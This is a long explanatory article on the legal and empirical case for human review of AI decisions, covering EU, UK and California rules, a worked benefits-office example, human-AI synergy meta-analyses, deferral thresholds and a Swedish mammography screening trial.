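Article 22 may change, but it has not yet. The campaign group EDRi (2026) warned in March that a Commission proposal would stop treating the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) then found that an early compromise text in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop that change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October. Talks with the European Parliament will start once its members agree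 on their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The office should plan around the existing article and check whether it has changed before signing a long contract.

### The café worker's claim under both laws

If the AI refuses the café worker's claim and sends the letter with nobody involved, the decision is solely automated. It also has a legal effect, because it settles whether she receives a benefit, so the office needs one of the exceptions. The office has no contract with her, and someone who needs help with the rent can hardly consent freely, so the exception has to come from a statute. Germany has such a statute in its social code, which allows fully automated decisions on benefits unless something in the case gives a reason for an official to handle it individually. Her brother's unexplained cash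 looks like such a reason.

Now suppose that a caseworker makes the decision. If she reads the file, finds the brother's letter and still concludes that the cash is income, the refusal is hers and Article 22 does not apply. If she accepts the recommendation in ten seconds, as her colleagues do with 98 refusals in every 100, a court could follow SCHUFA and find that the recommendation was the decision. The gap that worried the Court in SCHUFA is smaller here, because SCHUFA was a separate company selling scores to lenders, whereas the office runs the AI itself and the claimant knows whom to ask. But the authorities' guidance on token involvement supports the same finding. The office would be in a much better position if it had a record of what the caseworker opened and why she agreed.

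The office's plan to pay plain grants unless a caseworker objects may conflict with Article 22, a problem that did not come up in its analysis of harm. Article 22 covers favourable decisions as well as unfavourable ones, and a grant has a legal effect. A caseworker who could have objected but never looked at the claim has probably not taken part in the decision. The office may therefore need either a statute that authorises automated grants or a person who looks at each one. The risk is greatest where the AI grants less than the claimant asked for, since she then has a reason to complain.

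Once the AI Act's rules apply, the office will also have to show that its caseworkers can override and stop the system, and that they have the training and authority to do so. These requirements apply whether the system grants or refuses a claim.

The agent on a home user's computer falls largely outside both laws. Booking a hotel is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III), and the Act's duties for deployers and the GDPR do not apply to purely personal activity. Neither law requires the agent to ask before it pays, although payment rules may require the user to authenticate the transaction. An employer who uses the same agent to screen job applicants is in a different position, because recruitment is on the high-risk list. According to Legal 500, the draft guidelines do not let a provider rely on terms of use that forbid such work if its marketing promotes the product for it.

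### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but it has since rewritten Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, in force since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision is based on profiling. The government can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

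Parliament wrote into statute an idea that in the EU comes mainly from guidance, but it also relaxed the limits on automated decisions. A British organisation may now let a system make most significant decisions alone, provided it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records, which many disability claims would involve.

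Data protection law would probably allow a British office to refuse the café worker automatically and bring in a caseworker only if she asked for one. That is weaker protection for someone behind with the rent, because she has to understand the letter and act on it in time.

### California

The California Privacy Protection Agency gives more detail on what the person must do. Its regulations on automated decision-making technology cover tools that a business uses in place of human decision-making, or with so little human involvement that they substantially replace it. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. Businesses that use such tools for significant decisions, including those on jobs, loans, housing, education and healthcare, must comply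 by 1 January 2027. They must give people advance notice, an explanation on request and, with some exceptions, a chance to opt out. The regulations apply to businesses, so they would not cover a public benefits office.

A business can avoid these duties by giving a qualified person a real part in the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR works similarly. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, adding a person does not change the system's status. If a reviewer's presence takes a decision outside the rules, an organisation has a reason to hire the cheapest reviewer who will satisfy a regulator.

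California also has a law on discipline and dismissal, SB 947, enacted on 30 September 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a wider bill the year before, calling it "overly broad" and saying that the privacy agency's forthcoming regulations partly overlapped with it (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). The bill he signed leaves out hiring and promotion.

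Under SB 947, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee. If the employer relies primarily on such a system, a human reviewer must corroborate the result. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a system that reviews timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence. If the reviewer finds in the employee's file that the absences were protected leave, the employer cannot use the flag.

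The reviewer can corroborate the output using the data behind it or other material such as personnel records and witness interviews, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not base the decision on it. The employer must also tell the employee, in a separate written notice, that it relied primarily on the system, that a person corroborated the output, and whom to contact.

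The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors will enforce it, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. Legislators removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages, so workers depend on officials to bring a case.

SB 947 is stricter than the other rules in one respect, because the reviewer has to find support for the output, but that is different from looking for evidence against it. Under a similar duty in the benefits office, a caseworker could corroborate the cash deposits from the bank statements in a minute and never reach the brother's letter. The ban on using an incomplete or misleading output would help only if she read far enough to discover the problem. The duty in SB 947 also depends on the employer accepting that it relied "primarily" on the system,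 and an employer that wants to avoid the notice has a reason to deny this.

### What the legal minimum leaves open

| Rule | When it calls for a person | What that person needs or must do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | While a high-risk system is in use, from December 2027 at the earliest | Have competence, training and authority, and be able to override and stop the system |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In each decision with legal or similar effects, unless an exception applies | Be able to change the decision, and consider all the relevant data |
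| UK Act of 2025 | On request, after a significant decision in which nobody was meaningfully involved | Intervene in the decision |
| California privacy regulations | Never strictly, but a business without one has extra duties | Interpret and analyse the output, with authority to change the decision |
| California SB 947 | Before discipline or dismissal based primarily on a system | Corroborate the output, or leave it unused |

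These rules most consistently require a person who has the power to reach a different result from the system's. They give much less guidance on how good the review must be, and none sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that the reviewer must catch. Article 14 does require that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a claimant could argue that oversight which never finds a mistake is not effective. But the Act doesn't specify how to measure effectiveness, and whether reviewers catch errors in practice is a separate, empirical question.

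If the office cut its planned review time for each refusal or unclear claim from ten minutes to one, it could still show that a trained caseworker had an override button. A court might well call that a token gesture, but neither the AI Act nor the GDPR specifies how long a review must take to be adequate. The office has to set that standard itself, and to do so it needs to know how often its caseworkers and its AI are wrong.

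## Testing whether people, the AI or both should decide

The benefits office can measure these errors in a trial. It takes a sample of past claims, say 1,000, and asks senior caseworkers to establish the right answer to each. They get the full file and as much time as they need, but don't see the AI's recommendation. The office then compares three conditions, or arms. Ordinary caseworkers decide the claims without the AI, the AI decides them alone, and caseworkers decide them with the AI's recommendation in the ten minutes per claim they would have in practice.

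An office that doesn't plan to let the AI decide alone may see no point in testing it alone. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a randomised trial of a chatbot for caseworkers on American benefit programmes. The headline result was a 40% average improvement in the caseworkers' accuracy. This result is encouraging for an office that has already decided that a caseworker will answer every question, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot would have been more accurate without the caseworkers.

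Comparing people's results with and without an AI's help doesn't show whether the AI would do better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with an AI's help. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, so the people made its results worse. When the same researchers used the same design for identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. If the researchers had not tested the AI alone, the hotel reviews would have looked like the greater success, because the AI's help improved people's scores by 14 points on that task and 9 on the birds.

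Vaccaro and colleagues use "human augmentation" to mean that people with AI do better than people alone, and "synergy" to mean that the combination does better than either people or AI alone. An office that measures only augmentation can end up paying caseworkers to take part in decisions that the AI would make better alone.

The AI-alone arm has to test the system the office will use. On Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, a set of questions about SNAP, the American food benefit, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 36.6% without web search or multiple turns and 68.1% with both. A score from a different set-up could therefore be wrong by 30 points for the office's system.

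### Testing the AI alone without letting it decide

The law may require a caseworker for refusals, but the office can still test the AI alone without affecting any claimant. It only has to record what the AI would have decided on each past claim and compare that with the right answer.

Testing who should decide is harder when nobody can establish the right answer. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) studied 1,891 first-arrest cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either releases the arrested person on a signature or demands cash bail. A scoring tool called the Public Safety Assessment recommends one or the other, and the researchers randomly varied whether the judge saw its recommendation. If the judge demands bail, nobody learns how that person would have behaved if released on a signature. Statisticians call this the selective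 labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

The study had no AI-alone arm, but the researchers could set limits on how well the tool would have done. They knew the outcome for everyone the judge released, whatever the tool had recommended. The main unknown was how people would have behaved if the tool would have released them but the judge did not. Assuming that all of them would have behaved well gives the best case for the tool, and assuming that none would gives the worst. The range is narrow when the judge and the tool mostly agree.

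Seeing the recommendations did not significantly change the judge's error rate. The tool alone did worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, mainly because it recommended bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. The data are interim, and the researchers offer them as an illustration of their method, but they are still a reason not to assume that the algorithm always decides better than a person.

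The benefits office would create a similar problem if it measured errors by counting successful appeals, because a wrong refusal that the claimant did not appeal would count as correct. The trial therefore needs senior caseworkers to decide the correct answers, although this takes them time.

### What the experiments show on average

The largest collection of evidence is *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis, which is a study that pools the results of many experiments. AI agents found, screened and read the papers and extracted the numbers, with little human involvement. From 15,495 records, they selected 420 peer-reviewed papers reporting experiments in which people worked with generative AI. They extracted 1,955 effect sizes, each of which compares people working with AI to people working alone on one measure.

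The results are given in Hedges' g, which puts different measures on one scale. It is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within the groups), with a small correction for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 70% of people without it. The gain in percentage points depends on the standard deviation. If caseworkers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a g of 0.53 would mean a gain of less than 3 points.

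People and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). This figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because only 54 experiments tested the AI by itself, compared with 451 that measured the gain over unaided people. The AI-only arm, which most researchers leave out, is also the one an office is most tempted to omit.

The forerunner of this work, the 2024 meta-analysis that described the hotel reviews, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. It found almost the same pattern: the combination did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two parties (g = −0.23). Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). The agreement between the two analyses is reassuring because they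 share almost no studies.

Dividing the work may help. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments that gave people and AI different parts of a task had better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two did better alone. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments assigned separate sub-tasks in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. The *AutoAnalysis* result weakly supports splitting a claim into stages, as the benefits office did, instead of having a person and an AI each make the whole decision and then reconciling the two. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways, and they did not correct for having made many comparisons.

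The averages also predict little about any one office, because more than 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. They combine measures of speed and creative quality with measures of accuracy. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over unaided people, which can mean that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. The AI agents may also have missed or misread papers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI agent from another company's model family agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers. In a further 30 papers, it found no wrong numbers.

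The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. A typical study gave participants 30 cases, no practice, and no feedback on whether they were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, g against the better party was 0.12, compared with −0.17 in conditions without feedback, though neither figure differs clearly from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, where g was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. An explanation may be persuasive even when it is wrong, so people need to see outcomes to learn which explanations to believe.

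No study in the collection varied feedback experimentally, so Berger and colleagues treat their results as a reason to run better experiments. The benefits office should still decide whether its caseworkers will learn how their decisions turned out. If they will, the trial should begin with practice claims and show caseworkers the answers. If they won't, a trial with feedback would make the combination of caseworkers and AI look better than it will be in daily work.

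### When right overrides outnumber wrong ones

The averages don't explain why a person who is often right would make a good system worse. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives an exact condition for decisions with two possible answers, such as grant and refuse.

Suppose that the final decision departs from the AI's only where the caseworker disagrees with the AI. If they both say "grant", the office grants. Every departure is then an override, and there are two kinds. A right override replaces a wrong answer with a right one and adds one correct decision to the AI's total. A wrong override does the reverse and takes one away. All other decisions are the same as the AI's. Therefore:

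correct decisions by the pair = correct decisions by the AI + right overrides − wrong overrides

A caseworker and an AI together beat the AI alone only if her right overrides outnumber her wrong ones. They beat the caseworker alone only if the AI's advice leads her to drop more wrong answers than right ones. Synergy requires beating both. If the AI does better alone than she does, a pair that beats the AI also beats her, so the office only has to count right and wrong overrides.

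Suppose that in the trial of 1,000 claims, the AI alone gets 900 right. Caseworkers alone get 820 right, including 60 of the 100 that the AI gets wrong. Reviewers who see the AI's output correct 40 of its errors but overturn 50 of its right answers.

| Caseworker alone | AI alone | Claims | What reviewers do with the AI's output | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 760 | Keep the shared answer | 760 |
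| Wrong | Right | 140 | Wrongly overturn 50 | 90 |
| Right | Wrong | 60 | Correct 40 | 40 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | Keep the shared answer | 0 |
| | | 1,000 | | 890 |

The pair decides 890 claims correctly, ten fewer than the AI would have alone. A trial without the AI-alone arm would miss this. It would show only that the pair made 70 more correct decisions than caseworkers did unaided, and the office would probably consider that a success. Someone who always knew whether to believe the caseworker or the AI would score 960, because at least one of them is right on every claim except the last 40.

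These caseworkers can tell to some extent when the AI is wrong. They disagree with it on 200 claims and are right on 60 of them, or 30%, so overrides made at random among those claims would be right 30% of the time. Their actual overrides are right in 40 cases out of 90, or 44%. But overrides improve on the AI's decisions only if more than half are right, which is hard when the AI is so accurate, because most disagreements are the caseworker's mistake.

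The 960 also depends on the two parties making different mistakes. If caseworkers were right on only ten of the 100 cases the AI got wrong, always choosing the correct party would give just 910 correct decisions. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, find a similar limit in a statistical model, where no rule for combining the two parties' answers and stated confidence can beat the better party once their errors overlap too much.

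A difference of ten claims is too small to show whether the pair or the AI alone is more accurate. If right and wrong overrides were equally likely, a gap of at least ten between them would occur by chance about a third of the time in 90 overrides. With 10,000 claims and the same proportions, the gap would be 100 in 900 overrides, and one at least that large would occur by chance about once in a thousand trials. To compare the pair with the AI, senior caseworkers would only have to examine the 900 overrides rather than all 10,000 claims, because the pair and the AI gave the same answer on the rest.

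The office also has to decide whether all errors count equally. Suppose that the 40 corrected errors were all wrongful refusals, and that the 50 wrong overrides were all grants of money to people who did not qualify. The pair then makes more mistakes than the AI, but does less harm if a wrongful refusal is more than 1.25 times as bad as a wrong grant. Ben-Michael and colleagues include this kind of relative weight in their comparison of judges and algorithms. The office should choose its weight before it sees the results, so that it can't pick one that favours the arrangement it already prefers.

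### The dominance trap and the broken leg

Campagner and colleagues checked their condition against seven medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer, and then gave a final diagnosis. An override here means the clinician disagreed with the AI and kept their original diagnosis.

| Diagnosis | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Right overrides | Wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
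| Knee injuries (MRI) | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart rhythm (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Gut bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Gut inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal fractures | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

The combination beat both the clinicians alone and the AI alone in the last three studies, where correct overrides outnumbered wrong ones. It did not beat the AI in the other four. The simple equation does not fit the totals exactly, because clinicians sometimes abandoned an answer they shared with the AI, but it predicts the direction correctly in all seven studies.

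The AI was stronger than the people in all four failures. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI can prevent synergy if people fail to catch its remaining errors. They suggest that the AI's strength makes people less willing to correct it.

Their own counts point to a different explanation. In the knee study, when the radiologist was right and the AI wrong, the radiologist kept the right answer in 202 of 223 cases (91%), compared with about 85% in the other three failures. These clinicians were still resisting the AI, but they also resisted it when it was right. In the knee study, when the radiologist was wrong and the AI right, the radiologist kept the wrong answer in 238 of 284 cases. As an AI improves, clinicians have fewer of its errors to correct and more of its right answers to override, so the same resistance does more harm. The trap can therefore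 arise without any change in clinicians' attitudes, although such a change may make it worse over the years. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, and none lasted long enough to show how years of working with a good one affect clinicians.

The best reason to let a person override a stronger system is that the person sometimes has important information that the system lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl called this a "broken leg" case. A formula might predict from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore it, even if it is usually accurate. In the benefits office, a claimant might mention on the phone that the café where she works closed yesterday. The AI cannot take this into account because it isn't in her file.

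The brother's letter in the earlier claim is a slightly different case, because the AI had the letter and ranked it as unimportant. Campagner and colleagues count both cases as broken legs, since their definition covers any case where the person is right and the algorithm is wrong. The distinction is still useful to an office, because a better model might learn to weigh the letter properly but could not use a phone call that nobody recorded.

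Extra information does not help everyone. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. When the researchers trained a model on additional details from the case reports, such as homelessness and aggravating circumstances, it predicted the better judges' decisions more accurately and the weaker judges' decisions less accurately. The better judges may have been picking out the details that mattered, though the sample is small. Most people who believe they have spotted a decisive fact that an algorithm missed have probably spotted something less conclusive, such as a claimant who sounded evasive.

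An office also can't assume that people step in where the system is weakest. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. The benefits office could ask its caseworkers to name the fact behind each override and note whether the AI had it. If overrides based on facts the AI lacked are right 70% of the time and the others 35%, the office would know to encourage the first kind. It could also use a deferral rule to send only some claims to caseworkers, so that they would have fewer chances to overturn correct recommendations.

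### Reasons for a human decision other than accuracy

All of this measures success by the number of correct decisions. A claimant may reasonably also want someone to listen to her before the office takes away her rent money, and to get reasons afterwards from a person she can question. She may also think that a public body has no right to refuse her unless some official is answerable for the refusal. If she is right, a human decision could be worth having even when it is slightly less accurate.

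The 2024 meta-analysis accepts part of this objection, granting that improvement over unaided people can be the appropriate measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, adds that personal connection and trust are critical in advising, and that advisers learn things from students that are not available to the algorithm. It also warns that human discretion can do harm where good decisions depend mostly on accurate prediction. A benefits office does both kinds of work. It adds up income, which has a right answer, and it talks to claimants about matters such as a brother's money, where the conversation may depend on whether the claimant trusts the person asking.

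The objection shows that people should do certain tasks, but reviewing recommendations is rarely one of them. A caseworker who reads a file for ten minutes and confirms a refusal has not heard the claimant. If she signs reasons that the AI drafted, the claimant can question her, but she may not know why the claim failed. The office plans to spend 250 hours a month reviewing refusals and unclear claims. It might do more for legitimacy by spending some of those hours phoning claimants before refusing their claims.

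Being heard seems worthless if the listener cannot change the outcome, so the caseworker who hears a claimant must also have the power to override the AI and grant the claim. Caseworkers will sometimes grant claims wrongly, but an override is more likely to rest on a fact that the AI lacked if the caseworker has spoken to the claimant first. The office can test this by adding a fourth arm to the trial, in which caseworkers phone claimants before departing from the AI's recommendation.

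People who value a human decision for its own sake should also be willing to say how many extra errors it may cause. At the rates in the example, having caseworkers review everything produces ten more wrong decisions per 1,000 claims than the AI alone, or 100 more a month. Some of these errors leave households without money that the AI would have paid them, and a sympathetic official does not replace that money. The extra errors may be acceptable for refusals, where claimants have the most reason to want a hearing. They are hard to justify for plain grants, because hardly anyone asks to be heard before receiving the full amount they claimed. The office would not know about the extra errors without the AI-alone arm.

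## Choosing which cases go to a person

In the example trial, having caseworkers review every claim produced ten more errors per thousand than letting the AI decide alone. The office could instead use a deferral rule, which lets the AI decide some claims and passes the rest to a caseworker. The AI reads each claim and produces a recommendation and a confidence, its estimate of the chance that the recommendation is right. If the confidence reaches a set threshold, the office issues the AI's recommendation as its decision. Otherwise the claim joins a queue for a caseworker to decide.

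Campagner and colleagues describe deferral as delegation, because only one party makes each final judgement. Deferral can improve on the AI working alone only if the caseworker does better than the AI on the claims that reach her, so the choice of threshold matters.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose that a wrong decision costs C, a review costs r, a caseworker is wrong with probability e, and the AI is right with probability p. The expected cost of each option is:

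- AI decides: (1 − p) × C
- caseworker decides: e × C + r

The AI should decide when its expected cost is no higher, so when (1 − p) × C ≤ e × C + r. Dividing by C and rearranging gives:

p ≥ 1 − e − r/C

Caseworkers in the trial got 820 of 1,000 claims right on their own, so e is 0.18. Suppose a wrong decision costs £1,000, counting the harm to the claimant and the work of correcting it, and a review costs £20. The threshold is then 1 − 0.18 − 0.02 = 0.80. If the AI is 75% confident, the expected cost is £250 if it decides and £200 if a caseworker does, so the caseworker should decide. If the AI is 90% confident, the expected costs are £100 and £200, so the AI should decide.

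If an error costs only £100, the threshold falls to 0.62, because a £20 review is expensive compared with the mistake it might prevent. If an error costs less than £62.50, no review is worthwhile, because the threshold would be under 0.50 and an AI deciding between two answers is always at least 50% confident in the one it chooses.

As C grows, r/C shrinks towards zero and the threshold rises towards 0.82, the caseworkers' accuracy, but never exceeds it. If a mistake cost £100,000 and the AI were 90% confident, the expected cost would be £10,000 if the AI decided and £18,020 if a caseworker did. High stakes alone therefore do not justify review by someone who is wrong more often than the system.

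Costly errors can justify paying for a better reviewer. Suppose a senior caseworker spends longer on each file, gets 5% of claims wrong and costs £100 per claim. Sending her a claim is worthwhile if the AI's probability of being right is below 0.85 when an error costs £1,000, or below 0.94 when it costs £10,000.

The formula leaves out a claimant's interest in being heard, and the law may require a person to handle refusals, regardless of the AI's confidence. The formula also gives every error the same weight. An office that thinks a wrong refusal is worse than a wrong grant would have to weight the two separately.

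### When there are more cases than reviewers

Suppose 3,000 of the month's 10,000 claims fall below the threshold, and a reviewer needs half an hour per claim to read the whole file and phone the claimant. Reviewing them all would take 1,500 hours, but ten reviewers with 120 hours each have only 1,200, enough for 2,400 claims. The other 600 must wait or be decided on the AI's recommendation, and a household behind with the rent may not be able to wait.

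If errors are equally costly and reviews equally long, the office should send the 2,400 claims with the lowest confidence. If not, it should work out what each review would save:

saving = C × (1 − p − e) − r

The order in which people review claims should depend on the cost of an error and the time a review takes, as well as the AI's confidence. Suppose the AI is 55% confident about one claim, where an error would cost £300, and 70% confident about another, where an error would cost £1,000. Reviewing the first saves £61 on average and reviewing the second saves £100, so the second should go first even though the AI is more confident about it. But if the second takes a full hour to review, its review costs £40 and saves only £80 an hour. Reviewing the first saves £122 an hour, so it should then go first.

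The same calculation can help with staffing decisions. If every error costs £1,000 and the 600 unreviewed claims are spread evenly between 0.77 and 0.80, reviewing them would save an average of £15 each after the cost of review. The office therefore loses about £9,000 a month by not having two or three more reviewers.

Organisations sometimes choose the threshold to produce the workload they want. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* lists a simulation in which researchers set the threshold in advance so that about half of the examinations would need no human reading. Choosing a threshold this way makes staffing easy to plan, but it doesn't show whether the reduced workload is worth the extra mistakes.

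### Learning where people do better

The £9,000 figure is correct only if caseworkers would be right on 82% of those 600 claims, and they probably wouldn't be. In the trial they were right on 84% of the claims that the AI got right, but on only 60% of those it got wrong. If those rates hold at every level of AI confidence, caseworkers are less accurate on claims where the AI is less confident. The threshold then drops from 0.80 to about 0.77, and none of the 600 claims would be worth reviewing.

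The trial is invented, but the pattern is realistic. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared predictions by people and language models on forecasting and social-science benchmarks and found that the two groups' errors were positively correlated. Telling the models to look for factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

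A single average for e can also hide large differences between kinds of claim. In the table below, an error costs £1,000 and a review costs £20.

| Kind of claim | AI's confidence | Caseworkers right | Threshold for this kind | Who should decide | Under the fixed 0.80 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, irregular income | 0.75 | 70% | 0.68 | AI | Caseworker |
| Shared tenancy | 0.85 | 95% | 0.93 | Caseworker | AI |

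The fixed threshold sends caseworkers the accounts that the AI reads better than they do, and leaves the AI with the household arrangements that caseworkers understand better.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training a model to account for the person's accuracy when choosing which cases to pass on, which they call learning to defer. In their example, a system that detects melanoma is unreliable on tumours without pigment. A fixed rule passes those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the system should make the prediction itself. Madras and colleagues prove that learning to defer reduces to the fixed rule when the person's expected loss is the same on every case. They also point out that if reviewers are biased against a group, a less biased model should pass them fewer of that group's cases.

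A system can divide claims poorly if one model is trained to decide them and another is trained separately to predict when caseworkers will be right, with each claim going to whichever has the higher estimate. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives an example with two groups of people and an expert who judges the larger group perfectly. A simple model trained to fit both groups may fit neither. Results would be better if the expert took the larger group and the model was fitted to the smaller one, but the model can learn this division only if its training includes the expert's performance.

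Their method adds "defer" to the model's possible answers, which in the office's case are "grant" and "refuse". During training, the model's score on each claim rises with the weight it puts on the correct answer and, if the caseworker also got that claim right, with the weight it puts on "defer". Mozannar and Sontag prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this produces the best possible rule, which is to defer when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model. The method can also include a review cost, as the office's formula does.

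For each past case, the training data must include the information the model would see, the correct answer, and the person's decision. Many offices have the information and the decision, but few have established the correct answer independently. The benefits office has all three for its 1,000 trial claims. But those claims include only 180 caseworker errors, which is enough to compare a few broad kinds of claim but probably too few to train a detailed model. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes.

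Researchers have since extended the method. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes versions that choose among several experts, which could suit an office where one reviewer knows tenancy law and another knows business accounts. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method that handles missing expert decisions and controls how much work each party receives.

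Learned deferral has stronger mathematical support than evidence that it works with real staff. Madras and colleagues simulated their decision-makers because real decision data were hard to obtain, and Mozannar and Sontag also relied partly on synthetic experts. A benefits office would do well to start with separate thresholds for three or four kinds of claim, which gives some of the gain of learned deferral and uses reasoning that staff can check.

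### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening provides the best field evidence on routing cases by risk score. Screening programmes in Europe normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and many countries are short of radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether an AI system could identify which mammograms need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening.

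In the AI-supported group, the system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The AI never cleared a woman by itself, and its score determined only which examinations got a second reading. The radiologists could also see the score and, on examinations scoring 8 or more, marks on suspicious areas.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's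 last one.

| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end is just within the 20% increase that the researchers had decided before the trial to accept as "non-inferior". This is good evidence that the reduction in readings did not cause many more missed cancers, but it does not establish that there were fewer.

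The routing worked because most of the cancers were in the small share of examinations with the highest risk score. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) analysed the first 80,000 women. Among the 39,996 in the AI-supported group, 7% of examinations scored 10, and these included 208 of the 244 cancers that screening found. The 30,464 examinations that scored 1 to 7 included only six of the cancers, or about one per 5,000 examinations.

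The routing may explain few of the extra cancers found, since the marks and visible scores could have helped radiologists notice them, and the trial did not test each feature's effect separately. The radiologists' own judgement also affected the results. They were told to recall women in the riskiest 1% except for obvious false alarms, but Hernström and colleagues report that they recalled only 38.9% of these women. Most of the radiologists were experienced, and all worked at one centre with one AI system. The trial covered only one round of screening, as the health-care outlet AJMC (2026) notes, so it can't show how radiologists' habits would change over several years.

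A Spanish trial went further and let the AI clear low-risk examinations alone, while two radiologists with AI support read the rest (*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, 2026). Across 31,301 women, this reduced radiologists' workload by 64% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. It also raised recalls by 15%, which failed the trial's standard for non-inferiority. Radiologists also double-read every examination in the usual way, so the researchers could compare the two strategies on the same women. A screening programme that adopted the AI strategy to save time would lose this parallel reading as a check on the AI.

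### How routing fails

The formula depends on the AI being calibrated, which means that it should be right about 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence. The office can test this by grouping claims by stated confidence and checking the AI's decisions in each group against the correct answers. Suppose the AI was right on only 75% of the claims where it stated 90%. Sending those claims to caseworkers would have saved the office an expected £50 each, or £100,000 a month if there were 2,000 such claims.

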